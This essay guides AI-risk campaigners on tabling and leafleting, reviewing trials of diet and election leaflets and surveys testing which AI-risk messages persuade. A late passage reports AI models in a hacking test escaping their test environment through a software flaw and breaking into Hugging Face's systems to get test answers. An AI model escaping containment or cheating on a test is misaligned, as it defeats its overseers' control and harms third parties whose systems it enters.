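A volunteer who hands out 100 leaflets in two hours will hand out about eight fewer for every ten minutes spent in conversation. That is worthwhile if the other person might join the group, but not if they only want to win an argument. PauseAI calls positive conversations "very high-value" and tells volunteers to move on from negative or unproductive ones. Whether a conversation is worth the lost leaflets also depends on how much a leaflet influences its reader, which trials in other causes have tried to measure.

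Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, tells volunteers in its *Tabling / Stalling Method (from Portland, Oregon)* to identify active opponents and stop engaging with them, leaving flyers and links for them to read on their own. This saves time but conflicts with using a "Change my mind" sign, which invites those opponents to talk. A group that uses the sign could agree in advance to spend no more than, say, five minutes with a determined opponent.

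People are more likely to listen to the end of a short message. The robot's talk lasted 13, 19 or 26 seconds, chosen at random, and the shorter it was, the more people stayed to the end. Among the human leafleters, the fourth took the least time, under 20 seconds on average, and 86 per cent of those who stopped listened to the end, compared with 44 to 61 per cent for the other three. (The published head count for the fourth works out at 71 per cent, still the highest.) A shorter talk is easier to finish whatever it contains, so these results don't show that short messages persuade better. They do suggest saying the essential thing in the first 15 seconds and letting the listener ask for more.

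Two volunteers can avoid much of the dilemma if one hands out leaflets while the other talks, and they swap when either gets tired.

### Closing with a next step

A conversation that ends with "look us up" leaves all the work to the listener. PauseAI recommends a specific and immediate invitation, such as to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. *Mode 3* has a lighter closing, a card with a link to a two-minute overview. It takes a second to hand over and suits someone who is only curious, but that person has to remember it later.

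CCL tries to get visitors to write to their member of Congress at the table, on paper or on a phone. Anyone who wants to join signs up on their own phone, using a form that includes a choice of introductory sessions. This takes longer per person, and people who are unsure may refuse, but the letters are written before the group goes home. A group that mainly wants to recruit should copy the phone form, because it gets interested people to pick a date while they are still at the table.

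Extinction Rebellion uses a short electronic poll that also collects a phone number and email address, then follows up "early and often". People agree to polls easily, but answering questions about AI is not consent to receive campaign messages. The form should name the group, explain what it will send and have a separate box for people to tick if they want to hear more.

In England, data protection law requires a group to tell people how it will use their details, collect no more than it needs and keep those details secure. Campaign emails to individuals generally need consent. A sign-up list needs particular care because joining a campaign may reveal a person's political opinions, which the law treats as especially sensitive. The US has no general federal privacy law of this kind, though some states have their own and federal rules restrict automated texts. The English standard is sensible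 to follow anywhere.

On a paper sign-up sheet, each person can read the names above their own, and groups lose recruits whose handwriting they can't read. CCL's volunteers read the details back to catch mistakes. A phone form solves both problems but doesn't work without a signal, so it's worth bringing a clipboard as a backup. Volunteers should hand over the form or clipboard at the end of the conversation and avoid taking notes while someone is talking, because note-taking can make a chat feel like an interview.

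### Filming

PauseAI encourages volunteers to film or livestream their conversations and share them on social media. One good conversation could reach far more people online than walked past the table. But some people will avoid a camera, and those who stop may perform for it or hold back their views. A student who would admit in private that she is frightened may not want to say so in a video her classmates could see.

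Filming in a public place is generally lawful in both the US and England. But some US states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, and the owner of a private site can forbid cameras. An English group that publishes footage of identifiable people also has data protection duties. Volunteers should ask people before recording them and again before publishing the footage. A livestream leaves no chance to ask the second time. Keeping the camera at one end of the table lets people talk at the other end without being filmed.

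### Common failures

Most failures are visible during the session, while there is still time to fix them.

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches the table | Volunteers are sitting down and talking to each other | Stand in front and offer leaflets; move if a busier spot is close |
| One argument takes the whole shift | The pile of leaflets stops shrinking while people walk past | A partner interrupts with a question; the volunteer offers a link and a meeting date |
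| People refuse before they know the subject | They shake their heads at the word "flyer" | Mention AI in the first sentence |
| Pleasant conversations lead nowhere | The sign-up form is empty after an hour | Ask for one specific action |
| Helpers or invited visitors never arrive | They send messages asking where the table is | Send a photo and directions as well as the address |
| Security staff ask the group to leave | The volunteers cannot say who gave permission | Carry the booking or the written policy |

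Discarded leaflets are harder to interpret. For *Watching eyes on potential litter can reduce littering* (2015), Bateson, Robinson and colleagues fixed leaflets about bicycle theft to parked bikes at Newcastle University and watched what the owners did with them. In the first of two experiments, 16 per cent of cyclists given an ordinary leaflet threw it on the ground, compared with 5 per cent of those whose leaflet carried a large picture of staring eyes. None of the 316 cyclists used the nearby bins, and about 60 per cent took the leaflet away. People dropped fewer leaflets when someone else was close by.

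These cyclists had not chosen to take anything, so a volunteer who gives leaflets only to people who agree to take one should see less litter. She should still walk the route people took, check the ground and the bins, and pick up any litter she finds. Many discarded leaflets suggest that people accepted them out of politeness or saw at a glance that they did not want them. A clean pavement is only weak evidence that people read the leaflets, since they may have taken them home and thrown them away unread.

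When a whole session goes badly, PauseAI blames a weak or unfocused pitch, or a place with too few people. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to tell which was the problem. Beginners may also need time to get over their nerves. Nathan Metzger, a PauseAI volunteer who describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety, says in PauseAI's flyering guide that he felt physically ill at the thought of approaching strangers but went out alone anyway. He needed about an hour to get comfortable, and was then surprised to find himself enjoying it.

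## What trials of leaflets found

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of a leaflet about extinction risk from AI. The closest evidence comes from election campaigns and from animal advocates, who hand out several million leaflets a year in the US asking people to eat less meat. Trials of the diet leaflets mostly found effects too small to tell apart from zero. Election leaflets probably get a few extra people to vote, but there is little sign that campaign material changes whom people vote for.

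### A pamphlet and 200,000 meals

*Changing Hearts and Plates* (2021), by Haile, Jalil and colleagues, is the most careful of the diet trials. In the spring and autumn of 2019, experimenters stood at busy spots on an American college campus and invited students to join a study that involved receiving a pamphlet, without mentioning meat. The 685 students who took part signed a consent form and then received one of two randomly assigned pamphlets. One was *Compassionate Choices*, from the group Vegan Outreach, which describes conditions on factory farms and asks readers to stop eating meat. The other was about puppy mills and did not mention diet.

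Students at this college bought meals by swiping an ID card, and the cashier pressed a button for beef, poultry, fish or vegetarian. This gave the researchers records of about 200,000 purchases over four semesters, from before and after the pamphlets, so they could compare changes in the two groups. For example, if meat's share of meals fell by 3 percentage points among students who got the vegan pamphlet and by 2 among the others, the estimated effect would be 1 point.

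The estimate for the whole period was a fall of 0.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.3. For the semester when students received the pamphlet, the estimate was a fall of 1.0 point, with an interval from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.6. For later semesters, it was very close to zero.

Those intervals exclude any large effect, but a few students could still have given up meat. Meat featured in about 56 per cent of purchases, so if one student in 29 had given it up completely and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by 1.9 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a lasting conversion rate much above 3 per cent, but it can't exclude a rate of 1 per cent.

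Haile and colleagues had planned to analyze men and women separately. During the semester of the pamphlet, the share of meals at which men bought poultry or fish was 2.4 percentage points lower. The share at which women bought beef was about 1.5 points lower, but their total meat purchases did not fall. Both effects were clear only in the second month and then disappeared. The researchers had expected a larger effect on women, couldn't explain the pattern they found, and doubted that another trial would repeat it.

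### Why purchase records are better than surveys

Most diet trials ask people what they eat, so social desirability bias and poor memory can distort the results. One trial asked students how often they had eaten each kind of food in a typical week three months earlier, a question few people could answer accurately.

Haile and colleagues also surveyed their students a month after the pamphlet, so their trial shows what a survey alone would have missed. Only 49 per cent replied, and students who ate less meat were more likely to reply. Those who called themselves vegetarian had meat in about 17.5 per cent of their purchases, though some may have been buying lunch for friends. In the survey, 12.1 per cent of the students given the vegan pamphlet said they were vegetarian, compared with 17.8 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a group relying on the survey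 might have worried that its pamphlet was discouraging vegetarianism.

Purchase records have gaps too. These left out breakfasts, weekends and anything students ate off campus, and the cashiers' buttons didn't show whether a salad contained chicken. But the gaps affected both groups alike, and students weren't choosing what to buy to impress a researcher.

### How animal advocates changed their minds

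The early estimates came from advocates. Bruce Friedrich, a prominent campaigner, estimated that one in every 100 people who received a leaflet would change their eating habits. *Leafleting Intervention Report* (Greig, 2017) lists this figure among the evidence that did not come from a controlled trial.

In autumn 2012, two animal charities, Farm Sanctuary and The Humane League, tried to measure the effect of leaflets by handing them out at two large state universities on the East Coast and returning about two months later with a survey. They concluded that one recipient in 50 had become vegetarian or pescatarian because of the leaflet, and that one in 14 had greatly reduced their consumption of animal products. ExploreVeg, an advocacy group, called this "a great result" in *Farm Sanctuary's Leafleting Research* (2013).

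The survey could not support that conclusion. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which advises donors on which animal charities do the most good, later analysed the data and noted that only students who said they had received a leaflet could take part. Of the 489 who did, 16 had stopped eating red meat, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have stopped anyway. In *The Effectiveness of Leafletting on Reducing the Consumption of Animal Products in Dutch Students*, Flens and colleagues (2018) report that critics also faulted the early studies for not measuring what people ate before they got the leaflet and for using unrepresentative samples.

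ACE ran its own trial in 2013, at ten colleges in the US and Canada. Leafleters gave students either a vegan leaflet or one about animal abuse unrelated to diet, and a survey followed seven to nine weeks later. This was an improvement, but ACE had no record of who had received which leaflet, so its analysis plan sorted respondents by the leaflet they reported receiving. Before the results came in, the blogger jefftk pointed out in *Upcoming Studies on Veg Advocacy* (2013) that the trial could compare only people who remembered getting a flyer. Someone who was moved by a leaflet is more likely to remember it than someone who threw it away immediately. Faunalytics' *Leafleting Outreach Study (Fall 2013)* reports that some students also said they had received a leaflet that ACE had made up. ACE concluded that leaflets might lead a small number of people to give up meat, or one kind of meat,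 and leave everyone else's diet unchanged.

The Humane League's research arm tested eight leaflet designs on people attending a touring music festival and published the results in 2014. It surveyed 3,233 people, most of whom read a leaflet on the spot. Three months later, fewer than 600 answered a second survey. Only 45 of them were in the group that had received no leaflet, and that group reported the largest change in diet.

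The Humane League announced which designs worked best, estimating that leaflets about all farm animals spared 4.4 animals each and leaflets about chickens 1.8, but ACE's review of the raw data found no statistically significant difference between designs. The review also found that people later reported cutting their consumption of animal products by, on average, about a fifth as much as they had planned. Students who promise a volunteer that they will write to their representative may also do less than they intend.

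This did not immediately reduce enthusiasm for leafleting. In an earlier report, since archived, ACE described the evidence on leafleting as "among the strongest" for any method of animal advocacy. That may have been fair, given how little evidence there was for other methods.

### The 2017 meta-analysis

In 2017 Greig, working for ACE, pooled six trials in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The six were ACE's own trial, the festival trial, a second Humane League trial (2015), a trial by Hennessy (2016) at an American university, the Dutch trial by Flens and colleagues, and one by Animal Equality in Madrid (2014).

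The table gives the results for vegetarianism, which here means eating no animal products except dairy. An odds ratio of 1 means the leaflet made no difference, and a figure below 1 means vegetarianism was less common among people who got it.

| Trial | People analysed | Time after leaflet | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2013 | 623 | 7–9 weeks | 1.79 (0.59–5.47) |
| Humane League, 2014 | 577 | 3 months | 0.36 (0.09–1.45) |
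| Humane League, 2015 | 580 | 2–4 months | 1.16 (0.54–2.48) |
| Hennessy, 2016 | 320 | 3 weeks to a month | 0.59 (0.27–1.29) |
| Flens and colleagues | 252 | up to 3 months | 0.71 (0.04–13.6) |
| All five pooled | | | 0.85 (0.50–1.46) |

*Sample sizes and timings come from Animal Charity Evaluators' *Summary of Randomized Controlled Field Trials Particularly Relevant to Farmed Animal Advocacy*. Greig left the Madrid trial out of this calculation because its questions could not reliably identify new vegetarians.*

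If 10 per cent of people without a leaflet are vegetarian, the pooled figure gives a best estimate of 8.6 per cent among people with a leaflet, with an interval from about 5 to 14 per cent. If leaflets converted one person in 50, the figure would be 12 per cent, well inside that range. The meta-analysis therefore showed that there had never been good evidence for the old claim, though it did not refute it.

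Leaflets also had no clear effect on how much people ate of any individual food. For red meat, poultry, fish, eggs and dairy, every interval included zero, and the widest (for poultry) ran from a fall of 0.07 standard deviations to a rise of 0.16. For three of the five foods, the estimate was a slight increase in consumption after a leaflet. This is not a robust finding, and Greig did not regard it as one.

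Greig rated the trials on six kinds of bias and judged every trial to be at high risk of at least one. In the festival trial, 82 per cent of participants never answered the second survey, and more than half dropped out of each of the two other trials that reported their losses. All the trials relied on people's own accounts of what they ate. Organisations that carried out or supported leafleting appear to have paid for the trials, and the unflattering results took years to come out. Greig guessed that these problems would mostly exaggerate the benefits of leaflets, which makes the lack of any visible benefit stronger evidence that leaflets do little. But some of the flaws could hide a real effect. For example, if students misremember which leaflet they received, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks.

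The analysis also had weaknesses. Greig did not fix the method in advance, and no second person checked the data extraction. The analysis ignored how students at the same college tend to resemble one another, so its intervals are too narrow.

Animal Charity Evaluators (2017) acknowledged reaching "quite different conclusions" from its earlier report. It advised charities not to start or expand leafleting programmes if the money could go to something more promising, such as pressing companies to change how they treat animals. It still encouraged leafleting as an easy first task for new activists. Three experienced leafleters whom it interviewed thought online advertising and corporate campaigns were more effective, but none wanted leafleting to stop.

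In a discussion below the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's summary of its research, one of the researchers had the impression that many animal groups now do less leafleting and more policy work and corporate campaigning, but did not know whether the trials were the reason.

### The wider search for something that works

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 41 randomised studies of 112 ways to reduce meat eating, with about 87,000 participants. Each study had to have at least 25 people in each group and measure what they ate at least a day after the intervention began. The methods included leaflets, films, university lectures and rearranged menus.

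| What Green and colleagues pooled | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All 112 interventions | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |
| Educational materials, including leaflets | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07) |
| All interventions, corrected for publication bias | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

*A positive figure means that people ate less meat.*

The effect was 0.07 standard deviations, meaning that the average person who received an intervention did better than only about 53 per cent of the comparison group. Almost none of this effect remained after a correction for publication bias, which arises because researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked.

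Green and colleagues also pooled 22 studies that narrowly missed their inclusion criteria, for example because they had not assigned people at random. Adding these raised the overall effect from 0.07 to 0.2 standard deviations. Weak methods appear to produce encouraging results, as they have in past studies of leafleting.

This meta-analysis is not fully independent evidence, because it includes the trial by Haile and colleagues and several that Greig had pooled. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate it. Reinstein (2025), in *Can we do useful meta-analysis*, concluded from their reports that the meta-analysis was useful but had important limitations. I would not rely on its exact figures, but the estimate of 0.01 SD would have to be much too low for the true effect to be one that a volunteer could notice.

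### Leaflets in elections

Political scientists can run much bigger trials than animal charities because official records show who voted, so nobody needs to answer a survey. These bigger trials can detect effects that a campus trial would miss. Greig cites a review by Green and Gerber (2004), who pioneered these experiments. The review estimated that campaigns gain one extra vote for every 189 leaflets, a rise in turnout of about half a percentage point. The effect was only borderline statistically significant.

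A British trial found a far larger effect. Townsley (2018), in *Is it worth door-knocking?*, reported that party leaflets raised turnout by 4.3 percentage points and that visits from canvassers added only another 0.6. At that rate, it would take about 23 leaflets to gain a vote instead of 189. The two figures come from different countries and kinds of election, and a single trial's result can easily be well above or below the usual effect, so I would plan on something closer to the American figure.

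Changing people's choice of candidate is harder. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact, including mail and visits, and estimated an average effect of zero on vote choice in US general elections. Contact made long before election day sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had faded by the time they voted.

Leaflets that encourage people to vote therefore seem to work a little, while leaflets that try to persuade them to support a candidate mostly fail. Most people already agree that they should vote and only need a reminder, but a leaflet for a candidate has to overcome a loyalty that the reader may have held for decades.

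### Why leaflets do so little

Many people never read the leaflets they are given. The pamphlet in the trial by Haile and colleagues takes 5 to 15 minutes to read, and some students skimmed it or didn't open it, even though they had signed up for a study about a pamphlet. People who accept a leaflet on the way to a lecture haven't signed up for anything and will probably read less.

Losses at each later step add up quickly. Suppose that of 100 people who take a leaflet, 30 read it, 3 of those decide to do something, and 1 of the 3 is still doing it a month later. I made these rates up, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI leaflets. In this example, a leaflet that persuades a tenth of its readers to act has an effect after a month on only 1 per cent of the people who took it. Getting more people to read the first page could therefore matter as much as improving the argument.

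Other influences in a reader's life can also weaken the effect of a single exposure. Haile and colleagues suggest that the effects they saw in men and women, if real, may have been so brief because people ran out of motivation, slipped back into old habits or lost the new habit when they went home for the holidays.

Longer lessons have reduced meat consumption more than pamphlets have. In one campus trial, students who heard a 50-minute lecture on climate change and health cut the share of their meals bought with meat by 6.1 percentage points that semester, and a later paper reported that the reduction lasted three years. Students in a philosophy class on the ethics of eating meat cut back by 6.3 points for several weeks. The lecture made a different argument from the vegan pamphlet, so length may not explain all of the difference. But the philosophy class covered the same ethical issues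 as the pamphlet, and its students had to discuss them, not just read about them.

The third problem is that the people who respond may be the ones who needed the least persuading. In the month after the pamphlet, students who already called themselves vegetarian almost stopped buying poultry and fish, which fell by 13.1 percentage points as a share of their meals. Students who said the pamphlet had taught them about the treatment of farm animals showed no change, while those who said it hadn't cut their meat purchases by 3.6 percentage points. Haile and colleagues take this as a sign that the pamphlet worked on people who already knew about the issue.

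The evidence for this explanation is weak, though it fits PauseAI's advice to look for people who are already worried. Haile and colleagues tested 17 such characteristics over three periods, which makes 51 tests for meat alone. Two or three would look significant by chance even if the pamphlet had no effect. When the researchers corrected for this, none of the results remained significant.

### What carries over to AI risk

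Leaflets could change beliefs about AI even if they can't change diets. Giving up meat means acting differently several times a day, often among friends who still eat it, while believing that AI might cause human extinction doesn't require any change in daily behavior. Meat eaters also have a reason to dismiss what they read, since accepting it would mean either changing their habits or feeling guilty, and psychologists have documented the excuses people make to avoid this. Most passers-by don't have a similar reason to believe that AI is safe, though a computer science student might.

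The diet trials offer some evidence on this argument, and it is discouraging. Hennessy asked students about their beliefs as well as their meals. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of Leaflets*, the leaflets had little or no effect on how important students thought it was to treat animals humanely, or on whether they knew where to find a vegetarian meal. Only 320 students completed that trial, and most people probably opposed cruelty to animals already, so there was little room for improvement. There may be more room with extinction risk, because many people have never heard the reasoning behind it. Still, the leaflets' apparent failure to teach students something as simple as where to find a vegetarian meal is a reason for caution about how much a leaflet can teach people about AI.

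A belief that takes little effort to adopt may also be easy to lose. Someone who reads a vegan leaflet can act on it at her next meal, and each meal after that reminds her of it. Someone who reads an election leaflet only has to act on one day, when the election is being widely discussed. AI leaflets have no obvious equivalent. A reader can't stop the development of AI by changing what she buys, and if nothing else brings up the subject, she may have forgotten the argument by the end of term. News about AI now reminds her of the subject often, but without suggesting anything she can do.

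A group can reduce this problem by printing one specific request on the leaflet, such as to come to a meeting on a given evening or write to a representative. For a reader who is already worried, that request resembles a reminder to vote, which is the kind of leaflet with the better record. Convincing a sceptic is more like winning over a supporter of the other party, though the sceptic's opinion about AI is probably newer and less firmly held. Even among worried readers, one response per 189 leaflets is probably too hopeful, because going to a first meeting with strangers who talk about extinction asks much more of people than voting, which is familiar, widely approved of and something most people know how to do.

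I suspect that a typical AI leaflet changes somewhat more people's minds than a vegan leaflet changes people's diets, but that very few of those people go on to act. The trials don't establish either claim, but they do make it unlikely that a volunteer who hands out 100 leaflets has changed several people's lives, even if those people thanked her warmly.

### Whether a tiny effect is enough

Leaflets are so cheap that they could still be worthwhile. In an example from Haile and colleagues, a volunteer in a busy place hands out 100 of their 7-cent pamphlets in an hour, which costs $22 if her time is worth $15. If the pamphlets reduced the share of meals with meat by 1 percentage point for a month, an effect too small for their trial to detect, they would replace 60 meat meals at 37 cents each. That is as many as if two average meat eaters became vegetarians for the month. Someone who cares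 a lot about farm animals might think that is worth the money.

The same calculation is less favourable for AI groups at the prices PauseAI quotes. With colour printing at $1 a page and two hours to hand out 100 flyers, the session costs $130, about six times as much. Printing in black and white would cut the cost considerably. The bigger difficulty is that people have not agreed on a value for one person's belief about AI, whereas they might for a meal without meat.

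Low cost also doesn't help if the effect is negative. Matt Ball, one of the leafleters ACE interviewed, worried that vegan leaflets might lead readers to replace beef with chicken, and it takes many more chickens than cows to supply the same amount of meat. An AI leaflet could backfire too, since a reader who becomes convinced that AI will soon be immensely powerful might decide that her own country should build it first. A group can reduce this risk by asking a few readers what they took from a draft before printing thousands.

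The best remaining argument for leaflets is that they may occasionally reach someone who goes on to do a lot for the cause. In 1961 an animal rights group slipped a leaflet under the door of Ruth Harrison, who went on to write *Animal Machines*, a book that helped shape British policy on farm animals and influenced the philosopher Peter Singer. Greig reports that ACE's own executive director credited a leaflet with a significant role in his becoming an advocate. The man who gave it to him, Joe Espinosa, had also been partly won over by a leaflet. If only one leaflet in 50,000 reaches someone like this, a trial of 685 students is too small to detect the effect.

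Stories like these are hard to weigh, because people rarely tell stories about leaflets that had no effect, and a person with Harrison's sympathies might have found the cause some other way. In a survey of people who had given up meat, 8 per cent listed leaflets among their three main reasons for first changing their diet, compared with 43 per cent for documentaries and 38 per cent for books. Still, a group hoping for such a recruit should make the date and place of its next meeting the easiest thing to find on the leaflet.

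## Choosing what to say about AI risk

A leaflet has room for one main argument, so a group has to decide whether to lead with extinction, a recent event, expert opinion or something closer to the reader's own life. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on survey participants, who probably read more carefully than passers-by. The results suggest that the arguments are hard to rank, and don't clearly show which is best.

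### Ten arguments and a decoy

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. In the largest of the four rounds, which had 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it.

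The average estimate was 24 per cent before reading, and the arguments raised it by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. If everyone who changed their answer had picked the direction by coin toss, a split as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about 7 times in 100.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

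The decoy text, which was about music, ranked above some of the real arguments. It should have come last by a wide margin if people's answers reflected the strength of the arguments, so the ranking is a poor guide to how the real arguments compare. With 500 people and eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it. Two or three people who had forgotten their first answer could therefore move an argument several places. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. The introduction may also have affected people regardless of which text followed it.

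The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or people gaining tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last.

The evidence on the effect of counterarguments seems stronger. In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When later rounds left the counterarguments out, estimates rose on average. Something else may have differed between the rounds, but groups should still be wary of printing objections without answering them. A commenter on the survey suggested following each counterargument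 with a reply, which nobody has tested. Leaving objections out also has a drawback, since readers will eventually hear them from friends.

### Why asking people whether they changed is misleading

Wilson, who went on to run public workshops on AI safety, got a much more encouraging result from a pilot study of 100 Americans. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- a summary of experts' warnings
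- an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story about people gradually losing control of AI

The participants spent about three minutes on the material. Afterwards, 79 per cent said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned.

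That is about four times the share of people who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts survey, though the pilot asked about concern and the survey about probability. The pilot's method would also have produced a high figure even if the texts had very little effect. Social desirability bias pushes such answers upwards, and people may not remember exactly how worried they were before. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had an extra reason to give encouraging answers.

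A control group would have shown how much of the 79 per cent came from the question itself. If another 100 people had read about gardening and 50 of them had also said that they had become more concerned about AI, perhaps because the question reminded them of something in the news, the texts would account for only 29 percentage points. I made up the 50, but it is not absurd, given how well the text about music did.

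The pilot was also too small to show which text worked best. Readers of the story about losing control reported the largest change, and readers of the explanation of literal goals reported the smallest, but with about 25 people per text, the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson also cites a moderate effect size (Cohen's f) as confirmation that reading raised concern, but Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed in effect. It would be zero if all four had raised concern equally.

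### What larger trials found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, either about extinction and similar catastrophes, about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines.

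The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by a quarter of a point if one reader in four moved up a step and nobody else changed. In the third experiment, ratings on a ten-point scale rose by 0.31, but this could be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. So reading about extinction can make people take it a little more seriously for at least a few minutes, but the published results don't show whether the effect lasted.

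The experiments also help answer the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants thought present-day harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

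The tone of a message may matter as well as its subject. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk raised people's sense of the danger most, while hopeful messages increased support for regulation most, partly by making regulation seem more likely to work. This gives campaigners who want readers to act a reason to describe the remedy as well as the threat.

### Expert warnings or a real incident

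Many volunteers rely on experts, and PauseAI tells them that "arguments from authority carry weight". *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* recommends speaking about the danger with confidence, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have raised it. It argues that listeners pick up social cues, so they are less likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker seems ashamed to mention it. This is plausible for conversations, but it doesn't apply to leaflets, because it depends on how a person speaks.

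Expert opinion may have come last in the AI Impacts survey because of the number attached to it. Participants read that experts gave substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. Half of them had initially estimated the risk at 11 per cent or more, so the lower figure could reasonably have reassured them. Their estimates also covered disempowerment, which makes the two numbers hard to compare, but few readers would notice. A leaflet that quotes a low probability to show how worried experts are may likewise reassure people whose own estimates are higher.

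Which expert you cite also matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

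For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a story about an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that the July participants had dismissed as conjecture seemed plausible to them. They also started mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

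OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of the story. In an account first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out through a flaw in other software and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

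The details limit what a volunteer can claim. The models had been told to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards. They were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that harming anyone was a goal. The incident is good evidence that a leading company could not keep its models inside the limits it had set. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could kill everyone, so a volunteer still needs a separate argument for that claim.

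The dial tests are also weaker evidence than they look. Focus groups are small, their members aren't a random sample of the public, and people influence one another in discussion. Engagious changed several things between July and August, including the admission about Hollywood and the argument that AI was making people dumber, which became one that AI was dehumanising, and there was more news about AI in the meantime. The better reaction in August may therefore be partly due to changes other than the story, and nobody has shown that it lasted after the session.

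Still, there is good reason to expect an incident to work better than a warning. A reader who distrusts technology executives can dismiss a forecast from one of them as marketing, but it is harder to dismiss a company's admission that its own product broke into another company. The incident is also easy to check. Experts remain useful for explaining how loss of control in a test could lead to extinction, because no incident can demonstrate that.

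### Whether to open with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against opening with extinction. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. The team tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

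Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that no experiment has directly shown that these tendencies affect reactions to AI.

The test measured people's preferences between messages, not the messages' effects. A message about extinction could finish last even if it would move 10 people in 100 to act and a message about jobs would move 12, because most people might choose the jobs message every time. The test also used only three messages per theme, so one poor message could distort a theme's result. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for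 that theme. Among people aged 18 to 24, the group people mostly meet at a campus table, existential risk came fourth out of six.

A newer British trial comes closer to measuring action. People read about different harms from AI, and researchers then measured their willingness to act. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety. The lab wanted to learn how to turn passive concern into participation, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

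| Harm | Score on the index of willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

*The trial covered eleven harms in all. Environmental damage scored highest and extinction lowest.*

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so some did more than express an intention. But the index only compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, or that environmental damage moved seven times as many people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

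The essay argues that the same pattern appears outside the trial. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, and people near a proposed data centre can influence a local decision. The difference therefore reflects how winnable each campaign was as much as its message.

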